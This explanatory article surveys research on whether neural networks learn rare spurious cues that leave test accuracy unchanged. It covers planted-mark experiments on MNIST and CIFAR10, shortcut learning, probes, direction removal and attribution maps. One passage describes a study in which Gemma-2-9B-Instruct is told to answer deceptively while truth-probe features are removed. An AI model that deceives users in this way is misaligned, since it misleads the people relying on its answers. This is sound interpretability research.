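# Whether neural networks learn spurious cues that leave test accuracy unchanged

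## What it means to learn a cue that test accuracy does not show

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's answers mostly match the labels on a collection of examples, the training set. Before training, developers usually split their labelled data at random and set one part aside as a test set. The network's ordinary test accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly. Because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, this figure estimates how well the network will do on more data of the same kind. It does not show which properties of the input the network uses, and two networks with equal accuracy can rely on different ones.

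In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, the core feature, meaning the property that determines an image's label, is the shape of the pen stroke. Suppose someone adds a small bright square to the top-left corner of some of the training zeros, and to no other digit. The square is a spurious cue because it accompanies a label in the training data but does not determine it. A seven with a square in the corner is still a seven. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, ran experiments of this design with several kinds of mark and found that a handful of marked images can be enough for a network to link the mark with the label. They model an image as x = Φ(core, cue) and its label as y = g(core), so the label depends only on the core feature.

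Suppose the trained network gives "zero" a higher probability whenever the square is present, but scores as well on the test set as a network trained without the square. It has then learned a hidden association, which is a learned link between a spurious cue and a label that changes a model's outputs or internal activity but not its ordinary test accuracy.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a cue spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found that very few papers use a causal definition. Others call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or relying on it does social harm. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues,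 2026) defines spurious features as those whose link with the label tends to change when the data shift. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. A model that sorts landbirds from waterbirds by the scenery uses a spurious cue if its developers want it to recognise birds, but a relevant one if they want it to recognise habitats. The same survey holds that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The corner square is an example, because every training image with a square is a zero. Bell and Wang also observe that researchers typically investigate spuriousness only when a test set has exposed a failure. The ordinary test set never exposes one when the association is hidden.

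### How accuracy can stay the same

Accuracy cannot reveal the link if the test set contains the same correlation. Suppose someone added the squares to the images before the random split. The test zeros then carry squares at about the same rate as the training zeros, and no other test digit carries one. A network that answers "zero" whenever it detects a square is right every time it does so, so the link can only help its score. Data collected from the world behave like this by default, because a random split copies the regularities in the data into both parts. Some of those regularities hold in the world at large. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, for example, that waterbirds spend more of their time near water. Others arise from how the data were collected, for instance if a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures and on none of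 the landbird pictures.

A learned link between a cue and a class can cause mistakes and still barely change test accuracy if the cue is rare. Let q be the share of test images that carry the cue, and suppose that the link changes the network's predictions on those images only. The accuracy of a network with the link then differs by at most q from that of an otherwise identical network without it. If squares appear on 10 of 60,000 training images, and at the same rate in a test set of 10,000, q is about 0.017 per cent, or one or two test images. Across the MNIST networks that Yang and colleagues trained with different marks, numbers of marked images and random seeds, accuracy on unmarked test images had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, about six times q. However, training on marked images may also alter weights that the network needs for unmarked ones, and accuracy can then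 change by more than q.

A cue can also be common in the test set, contradict the label there, and still change no answer, because the core feature outweighs it. Take a network that tells zeros from ones, and let every training image carry a square, usually in the left corner on zeros and in the right corner on ones. Write the core feature as +1 for the shape of a zero and −1 for the shape of a one. Write the cue as +1 for a square on the left and −1 for a square on the right. Suppose that the network's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability it gives "zero" divided by the probability it gives "one", are

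log-odds = 4 × core + 1 × cue.

Log-odds of s correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for "zero", which is 0.5 when s = 0. A zero with its square on the left is a congruent example, meaning that the cue and the core feature indicate the same label. Its score is 4 + 1 = 5, which gives a probability of about 0.993. A zero with its square on the right is a conflict example, meaning that they indicate different labels. Its score is 4 − 1 = 3, which gives a probability of about 0.953. The network classifies both correctly, and it would reach 100 per cent accuracy on a test set of only conflict examples if the digits were clear.

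Blurring the digit can reduce the core feature from 1 to 0.2. The congruent zero then scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, a probability of 0.858, and is still classified correctly. The conflict zero scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, a probability of 0.450, and the network classifies it as a one. A zero with core value c and the wrong square scores 4c − 1, which is positive only if c exceeds 0.25. Moving the square from left to right lowers the log-odds by 2 whether the digit is sharp or blurred. This lowers the probability of the correct label by 4 percentage points on the sharp digit and 41 on the blurred one, but accuracy changes only if the score changes sign.

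Some theoretical work supports this picture, although real networks are not sums of two terms. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) separates the core feature's contribution to a model's output from the spurious cue's. In its simplified account of training, the cue raises or lowers an example's loss (the error measure that training reduces) however strong the core feature is. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports experiments on small two-layer networks in which the cue kept its influence after the network had learned the true feature. Separate groups of units carried the cue and the true feature.

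### Shortcut learning

In the better-known case, the network learns the cue instead of the core feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the name shortcut learning, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In both the training images and the ordinary test images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location, so accuracy on the ordinary test does not show which one the network learned. When the link between location and category was broken, the network fell to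 random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied on each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

A network that has taken a shortcut and one with a hidden association can have the same ordinary accuracy but behave very differently on conflict examples. The table compares the 4-to-1 network with one that ignores the cue and one that uses only the cue. Each entry is the probability the network gives the correct label for a true zero.

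| Log-odds | Clear digit, congruent | Clear digit, conflict | Blurred digit, congruent | Blurred digit, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × core | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| 4 × core + 1 × cue | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.858 | 0.450 |
| 4 × cue | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

Swapping the squares on clear digits exposes the cue-only network, which gets every conflict example wrong, but the 4-to-1 network passes the same test. Failures like those of the star-and-moon network and the pneumonia classifier are therefore good evidence that networks use cues instead of core features, but weak evidence about how often networks learn cues while also using core features.

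Whether a network could ignore the cue without losing accuracy depends on the task. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink with which doctors had marked lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate network on such data has to use the ink. In many perception tasks, by contrast, the core feature is enough. It predicts the training labels perfectly, while the cue predicts them imperfectly. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this as one of the most canonical settings in the field. Training is then what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecified, because many different networks reach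 equivalent accuracy on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks which differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, could diverge widely on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. The digit task is underspecified in this sense, because a network that ignored the squares would do just as well on the ordinary test.

### Encoding a cue and using it

A network encodes a property if an observer can read the property from the network's internal activity, and uses the property if it affects the network's answers. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity. If a probe detects the corner square, then information about the square is present at that point in the network, but the square may not make the network more likely to answer "zero".

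In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that probes can recover information a network did not need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered the tense of other sentences about as well as they did from networks trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data: 82.8 against 82.9 per cent for one architecture, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, probes of the same architecture scored 82.5 per cent when training started from pretrained vectors and 61.4 per cent when it started from random ones. High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State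 Equivalence* (2026) cites a result of Voita and Titov in which probes scored 97.5 per cent on a real linguistic property and 91.9 per cent on a control task with arbitrary labels.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to establish that it uses a property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) point out that a network can use a property only if the property is extractable, but an extractable property may go unused. They studied how BERT, an early language model, chooses between verb forms such as "goes" and "go". They trained a linear probe to read singular or plural from BERT's internal activity, erased the direction the probe relied on, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could recover the distinction. They reasoned that this removal should harm BERT's choice of verb form if BERT had been using that encoding, and they concluded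 from their experiments that it had been.

The intervention is easier with the digit network, because an experimenter can add the square without changing the rest of the image and see whether the log-odds change. Other properties are harder to edit this way. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, consider it unclear how to establish whether a diagnostic model uses the patient characteristics it encodes. The definition of a hidden association also includes a case between encoding and use, in which the square pushes internal activity towards the pattern typical of zeros without changing the output. This goes beyond encoding because the network has connected the square with the label.

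### Consequences without a loss of accuracy

An association that leaves test accuracy unchanged can still matter, because it can affect predictions when the data shift and can reveal what was in the training set. The blurred digit is an example of such a shift, and so would be new images in which sevens had the square. The privacy risk comes from cues found in only a few training examples. Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, trained a face-recognition network on data that included a picture of Tony Blair against a distinctive pink background. The network relied on his face in three test pictures but on the background in that training picture, which an attacker with access to the network's internals could take as evidence that the picture was in the training set. Yang and colleagues add that an attacker could use output probabilities alone, by presenting other people against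 pink backgrounds and checking whether "Tony Blair" becomes more likely. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, found a related leak with common cues. In a data set of landbirds and waterbirds, attacks to identify training examples were up to about ten times as successful on a minority group that went against the usual pairing of bird and background. Zhang and colleagues attribute the leak to memorisation, and the networks were also much less accurate on such groups, so the result is less directly relevant to associations that leave accuracy unchanged.

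## How a hidden association is measured

Researchers detect a hidden association by comparing a network's outputs on inputs that differ in the cue, or by examining and altering its internal activity. Nearly all these methods require researchers to already suspect a particular cue.

### Adding the cue to test inputs

The most direct test is to add the suspected cue to test inputs and compare the outputs with and without it. In the digit example, the experimenter records the probability the network assigns to "zero" for a test image, adds the square to the corner, and records the probability again. The pen stroke is the same in both versions, so any difference comes from the square.

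Yang and colleagues turned this comparison into a single number, the spurious score. Let f(x) be the probability the network gives the target label, meaning the label that the cue accompanied in training. The spurious score is the share of test inputs x for which

f(x with cue) − f(x) > ε.

They set the threshold ε to 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for the ten digits, so that tiny numerical differences would not count. They counted inputs instead of averaging the differences because they did not know in advance how a network's probabilities would scale. They report that other thresholds led to similar conclusions.

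The five invented test images below show how the score works. Suppose the square multiplies the odds of "zero" by four on every image, where the odds are the probability of "zero" divided by the combined probability of the other nine digits.

| Test image | P("zero") without square | P("zero") with square | Rise | Above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear seven | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 | No |
| Clear zero | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.015 | No |
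| Clear six | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.055 | No |
| Blurred six | 0.100 | 0.308 | 0.208 | Yes |
| Blurred zero | 0.400 | 0.727 | 0.327 | Yes |

Two of the five images exceed the threshold, so the spurious score is 0.4. The square changes the odds equally on all five, but the probability changes little when the digit is clear because it is already close to 0 or 1. The score would be 0 on the three clear images alone, so a score of 0 does not rule out an association.

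The number of classes also affects the spurious score. With two classes, ε is 0.5, which is a high threshold. In the two-digit network with log-odds of 4 × core + 1 × cue, moving the square from one corner to the other changes the log-odds by 2. That can raise a probability by at most 0.46, from 0.27 to 0.73, so the network's spurious score would be 0 on any test set. This problem does not affect Yang and colleagues' planted-mark experiments, which all used ten classes.

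A network can get a positive score without having learned the link from the marked images, because the mark might resemble part of a zero or cover part of another digit. Yang and colleagues therefore also scored networks trained on the unmodified data, and they repeated each measurement on five networks with different random seeds. A score clearly above that of the networks trained on unmodified data is evidence of learning, and in some of their experiments three marked images were enough to produce such a score.

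Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a stricter score. They took inputs that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the target label, added the cue, and calculated the share that the network then assigned to that label. In the invented example, this score is 0 if the network still labels the blurred six as a six. The score is a good test for a shortcut, but it misses any association too weak to change a label.

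### Congruent and conflict examples

An investigator can also compare the network's accuracy on congruent and conflict examples. Lower accuracy on the conflict examples shows that the cue changes some of the network's answers. If accuracy is equal, the cue either changes no answers or corrects as many as it makes wrong.

Log-odds are more sensitive than accuracy because they can change while the predicted label stays the same, as when the two-digit network's log-odds for a clear digit fall from 5 to 3. Psychologists often compare reaction times on congruent and conflict items for a similar reason, since people can be slower on conflict items without making more mistakes.

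The comparison is reliable only if the examples separate the cue from the core feature. A square in the corner is easy to see and does not overlap with the digit, but many natural cues are harder to separate. The best-known conflict test for image classifiers, the cue-conflict benchmark, uses a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of a bear with the texture of a clock. It has 1,280 images. Shape bias is the number of images a network labels by shape, divided by the number it labels by either shape or texture.

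Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found several faults in this benchmark. The program does not separate the cues cleanly, and outlines of the original object can remain visible in the texture. It also does not control how much of each cue an image contains. One image shows a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, but the keyboard is unrecognisable. A network that labels such an image by texture may have had no usable shape to go on. People also had trouble identifying the cues. Agreement among 88 participants was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

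The shape bias score does not measure how often a network identifies shapes or textures correctly. A network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent. The benchmark also counts only a preselected set of labels, so a network whose top choice among all its labels is "rabbit" can receive credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not on the list. Convolutional networks, a common type, identified 20 per cent of shapes and 30 per cent of textures on the restricted list, but 4 and 21 per cent when all their labels counted.

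Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. Agreement between participants rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The network's score on each image is 1 divided by the correct label's rank among all its labels. A correct label in second place scores 1/2 and one in hundredth place scores 1/100, whereas accuracy gives both 0. Separate averages over the shape images and the texture images measure the network's sensitivity to each cue.

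ResNet-50, a standard network, had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old benchmark and 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new one. This is a good reason to distrust claims about which cue a network prefers that depend on the old images alone. However, the new benchmark presents shape and texture separately, so it measures how well a network can use each cue, not which one prevails when they disagree. Kim and colleagues also validated it partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected. The ranking can also miss a hidden association, because a cue that lowers the correct label's log-odds from 5 to 3 still leaves that label in first place.

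### The cue without the core feature

If the network still tends to give the target label after the investigator masks the core feature, the cue alone is enough to influence it. Given an image with a square on the left and no digit, the two-digit network assigns "zero" log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73. A network that ignored the square would give 0.5. This test detects an association that accuracy on clear conflict examples misses. However, both the two-digit network and a network that had learned only the square would label every such image according to its square, so accuracy on cue-only inputs does not show how much the cue matters when the core feature is present.

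Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They covered the object in each of 31,801 test photographs with a white patch and tested 32 networks on the altered images. Guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. Among the networks they list individually, accuracy ranged from 0.89 per cent for ResNet-18 to 5.88 per cent for a much larger network. On the unmodified photographs, ResNet-18 scored 74.3 per cent and the larger network scored 87.4 per cent.

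The more accurate networks lost less accuracy than the others when the background was replaced and the object was kept. They could thus extract more information from the background alone, while depending on it less when the object was visible.

Masking is also hard to do completely. Sehwag and colleagues found that some objects, such as one ant among several, had no label and so stayed in the picture. They excluded photographs whose object filled less than 5 per cent of the image, because most networks still classified these correctly after masking. For the rest, they compared networks with each other, assuming that leftover objects would affect them all. This may not remove the problem, since a better network is more likely to recognise a leftover ant.

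### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information, as the experiments on verb tense demonstrated. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the information may be in a form that a simple classifier cannot extract. Since the probe is itself a classifier trained on data, it can also learn a spurious cue of its own.

If an investigator trains a probe to detect the shape of a zero, using images in which most zeros have a square in the corner, the probe can score well by detecting the square. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe for parts of speech may pick up word frequency, which correlates with them. The probe's accuracy does not show which feature it detects. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the network's internal activity, and the weights define a direction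 in the space of possible activity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, and the network may use none of them. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes conditional probing as a way to control for correlated features, but this method still establishes only a correlation.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why a probe may favour the cue even when the core feature is available. Training usually penalises large weights. If the activity varies widely along a direction, a small weight is enough to make a large difference to the probe's output, so that direction is cheap to use. Let λₖ be the variance of the activity along direction k, and let vₖ be the effect on the output of moving one standard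 deviation along it. The penalty is then proportional to

v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

For the same effect on the output, the penalty on a cue whose direction has a variance of 25 is 1/25 of the penalty on a core feature whose direction has a variance of 1. If cues tend to occupy high-variance directions, the penalty biases the probe towards them.

Whitening removes this advantage. It transforms the activity so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated, and the investigator does not need to know the cue. Holstege and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a data set in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Whitening raised the probe's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points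 compared with standardisation, which rescales each number separately but leaves the correlations. The network therefore already contained the information needed to recognise the birds, and a poor result from the ordinary probe would have been weak evidence that it was missing.

Whitening also helped on a data set of faces, where hair colour correlates with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "not" often accompany contradictions. Whitening helps only when the cue is the feature that varies most, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not correspond to directions of high variance. They also suggest that the task may require these words.

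The opposite error is possible as well. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that probes trained with no penalty on large weights can rely on directions that hardly vary at all. For a direction with variance σ² and covariance c with the property of interest, the weight in their analysis is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ here is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0 and σ² is tiny, even a small accidental covariance produces an enormous weight.

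Researchers trained probes to read people's birth years from the internal activity of the language model Llama-2-7B. The probe without a penalty had a mean squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.251 for the best penalised probe. They then took the model's activity for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's value, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's. Using the unpenalised probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while using the penalised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1.

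Emneby and colleagues tested the birth-year probes on the same examples they had trained them on, which makes the unpenalised probe look better than it is. But they found the same pattern in a small network for which they could list every possible input sequence up to a fixed length, so chance in sampling was not the only cause. Whitening also makes low-variance directions easier for a probe to use, so it can improve the probe's predictions without making its direction a better guide to what the network uses.

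### Removing a direction and observing the output

To test whether a network uses a cue, an investigator can remove the cue's direction from the internal activity. For the corner square, one way to find a direction v is to subtract the average activity on unmarked images from the average on the same images with squares, and scale the result to length 1. If h is the activity on a new image, the edited activity is

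h − (v · h)v.

The network then completes its computation from the edited activity. If the square now has less effect on the log-odds, and the network still recognises unmarked digits, then it was using that direction to carry the cue. If nothing changes, the direction may be irrelevant, or the network may also carry the same information elsewhere. Lasri and colleagues therefore removed more than one direction. Removing a single unit works the same way, with v as that unit's direction. Removing random directions serves as a control, because any edit may disturb the network.

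Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed features from a language model to compare what a probe detects with what the model uses. They gave the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of separate features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the direction of a truth probe, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

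Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent of answers, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken it.

Some of this gap arises because Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the figures were 12.2 per cent for the shared features, 8.5 per cent for those specific to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. The order was the same, but the probe's own features had more effect than the headline comparison suggests. Counting changed answers is also a coarse way to measure a hidden association, because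 it misses effects too small to change the answer. The difference between the scores for "True" and "False", which Tiwari and colleagues recorded, would show such effects.

### Attribution maps and unsuspected cues

Attribution methods appear to work without an investigator having to suspect a particular cue first. They score each part of an input by its importance to the output, and for an image these scores form a map. In principle, a bright patch in the corner of the map could alert the investigator to a square that nobody had thought to check.

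Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this works by training networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class as a spurious cue. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it moved more than 85 per cent of other images into that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10 per cent for every cue and class. They then compared the maps from four attribution methods, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

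The methods did fairly well when the cue was visible in the image. For hand X-rays with the tag, the maps of networks that relied on it had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But on the same X-rays, the maps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.51 to 0.68 to those of the networks that relied on the tag, so an investigator could easily conclude that a normal network relied on it too. A few of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, since a network with a weak link to the tag could still count as normal.

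When the X-rays had no tag, as would happen if the investigator did not know to look for one, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. By the rule of thumb Adebayo and colleagues use, values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so the maps did differ for three of the methods. The researchers still conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. In practice, an investigator has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight the tag. All four methods had difficulty detecting the blurred background, even when it was present.

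The study included two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the investigator defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them specifically, but tests of other concepts did not reveal a problem. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an output. It was useful only if the investigator chose a test image that contained the cue.

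Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about spurious cues gave classifiers that relied on one a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested, so none of these groups conclusively rejected them. Among people who had been warned, only those given concept activation explanations conclusively rejected the classifiers, with a median rating of 2. These classifiers relied on their cues strongly enough to change most labels, so a hidden association would probably be even harder to notice.

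Later work mostly supports this 2022 result, although some suggests possible improvements. *ViG-Bias* (2024) found that maps from Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, overlapped more with a known spurious region on conflict examples. This is encouraging for cues an investigator can already locate. But *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) reports that adding a spurious feature made explanations match the important features less well for every method and model type tested. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an animal classifier that had learned to rely on a patch in its training images. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch on a misclassified test image that lacked it, but tracing the prediction back to regions of the training images did.

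Another approach is to look for patterns across many maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most analyses examine one image at a time, with no statistical test for the whole data set. It cites earlier work that found recurring spurious strategies by grouping similar maps, without prior knowledge of the cue. Its own method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests whether the rankings differ between networks. These methods reduce the need to guess the cue, but they are best suited to cues that appear in a consistent place in the image.

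The table compares what each method requires with what it can miss.

| Method | What the investigator needs beforehand | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious score | The cue, its target label, a way to add it to inputs, and a control network | Associations that raise probabilities by less than the threshold |
| Accuracy on congruent and conflict examples | The cue, the core feature, and examples in which they disagree | Any association that the core feature outweighs |
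| Log-odds on congruent and conflict examples | The same examples, and the network's output probabilities | Effects that cancel out in the average, or that change only internal activity |
| Cue-only inputs | The location of the core feature, and a way to mask it completely | Cues that have an effect only alongside the core feature |
| Probe | The property to look for, and labelled examples in which it varies separately from other properties | Whether the network uses the property, and information that a simple classifier cannot extract |
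| Removal of a direction or unit | A direction or unit that may carry the cue, and random controls | Copies of the same information elsewhere in the network |
| Attribution map | In principle nothing, but in practice an input that contains the cue | Cues absent from the inspected input, and diffuse cues such as blur |

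## Experiments that plant a cue in a handful of training examples

An experimenter who plants a cue knows which training images carry it and can train an otherwise identical network without it. Yang and colleagues used this design to find out how few marked images a network needs to link a mark with a label. They worked with three standard ten-class collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The first two have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR10 has 50,000.

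### How few marked images are enough

The experiments used seven marks. Three were patterns of increasing strength that changed only a few pixels. Another three were random noise spread across the image, with pixel values ranging from 0 to a maximum of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The researchers generated each noise pattern once, so every marked image in an experiment carried the same one. The last mark resembled the digit 1, and they added it to images of the digit 0.

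For each experiment, they chose a target class and added a mark to a random selection of its training images. The target was one of the first two classes in each dataset, which are zeros and ones in MNIST, T-shirts and trousers in Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR10. They marked between 0 and 5,000 images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and between 0 and 1,000 in CIFAR10. For each setting, they trained five networks with different random seeds. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet20, a small convolutional network, for CIFAR10.

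With the strongest noise pattern, the spurious score rose significantly when the number of marked images increased from zero to three, in all three datasets and for both target classes. Three images are 0.005 per cent of the MNIST training set, and in some cases a single marked image was enough. The networks also learned to associate the mark shaped like a 1 with the digit 0. They learned the marks on CIFAR10 even though training randomly shifted and flipped the images, which changed the marks' positions.

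The noise patterns generally produced higher spurious scores than the small patterns, and Yang and colleagues suggest that networks learn dispersed marks more easily than local ones. However, the noise also changed the images more. On CIFAR10, the average distance between an image and its marked version (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) was 4.34 for the strongest small pattern, 7.72 for the weakest noise and 23.20 for the strongest noise. Across the marks, the correlation between this distance and the average spurious score was 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 on CIFAR10. The larger changes alone may therefore explain the higher scores for noise.

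The type of network mattered too. With fewer than 100 marked images, only the fully connected networks clearly learned the strongest small pattern. A simple convolutional network needed somewhat more, and the larger convolutional networks (several ResNets and VGG16) did not learn it. The number of weights does not explain this, since VGG16 has 134 million and ResNet20 has 270,000. Yang and colleagues proposed that a network which reacts strongly to a few pixels would also learn small marks more readily. To test this, they blanked out random pixels and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. The fully connected networks reacted least, keeping an average probability of about 0.9 with half the non-zero pixels gone. Yang and colleagues treat this result as support for their proposal, but it is evidence against it.

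### Whether accuracy on unmarked images changed

Yang and colleagues also tested the networks on the original, unmarked test images and concluded that accuracy changed little. The table gives their results, in per cent, for all marks, numbers of marked images and seeds combined. The last column, a rough calculation from their standard deviations, gives the difference in percentage points that a comparison between two groups of five networks could easily miss (twice the standard error of the difference).

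| Collection | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Difference easily missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.9 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The evidence that the marks leave test accuracy unchanged is good for MNIST and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the best and worst networks differ by 4.4 percentage points. That range covers networks from every setting, so we can't tell from it whether the marks or the random seeds caused the difference. The lowest accuracy is about three standard deviations below the mean and the highest is only 1.3 above it, so at least one network did unusually badly.

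That network may simply have had a poor training run. Another possible cause is that, in some settings, 5,000 of Fashion-MNIST's 6,000 training T-shirts carried the mark, so a network might fail to recognise some T-shirts without it. Yang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of marked images and saw little change, which is evidence against a large effect. But a one-point loss on Fashion-MNIST could go unnoticed.

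The argument depends less on these measurements for the rarest marks, because a few marked training images could noticeably change ordinary test accuracy only by altering how the network classifies unmarked images. With 5,000 marked training images, accuracy on unmarked images is no longer a good estimate of ordinary test accuracy, because about 8 per cent of a test set drawn like the training data would carry the mark.

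### What happens when the mark appears on other classes

Yang and colleagues created conflict examples by adding the mark to every test image outside the target class. Even networks trained without the mark lost accuracy on these images, especially with the strongest noise. Accuracy started to fall further when around 10 to 100 training images carried the mark, or 0.017 to 0.17 per cent of the MNIST training set.

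Low accuracy on marked images does not by itself show that a network has learned the mark, because strong noise hides part of the picture and would make it harder to classify anyway. Only the drop in accuracy beyond what the noise itself causes can be due to the marked training images.

The same problem affects the finding that one to three images are enough. In the two-digit example, the square changed probabilities far more when the digit was blurred. The strongest noise is the cue, but it also weakens the core feature, so even a slight association can produce a high spurious score. A higher score than in networks trained without the cue is still evidence of learning, but the increase may overstate how much the association would affect a clear image. Testing the networks with fresh noise of the same strength would show whether they had learned that particular pattern or were just more likely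 to choose the target class for any noisy image.

When few images carried the mark, those images were also generally easier to identify as training data. A membership-inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training set, was usually more accurate on them than on images overall. All the marked images had been in the training set, so an attack that answered "yes" too often would also do well on them. This bias alone would not explain why the attack did better when marked images were rarer.

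### Rare backgrounds in natural photographs

A planted mark is artificial, so Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on NICO++, a collection of 55,838 photographs in sixty object classes. Each photograph is labelled with both an object, such as a bear or a bicycle, and a context, such as autumn, grass or dim light. In each trial, they removed one context from the training images, then put back a small number of images that showed that context with a single target class. If the only autumn pictures in training show aeroplanes, a network might label a bear in an autumn forest as an aeroplane.

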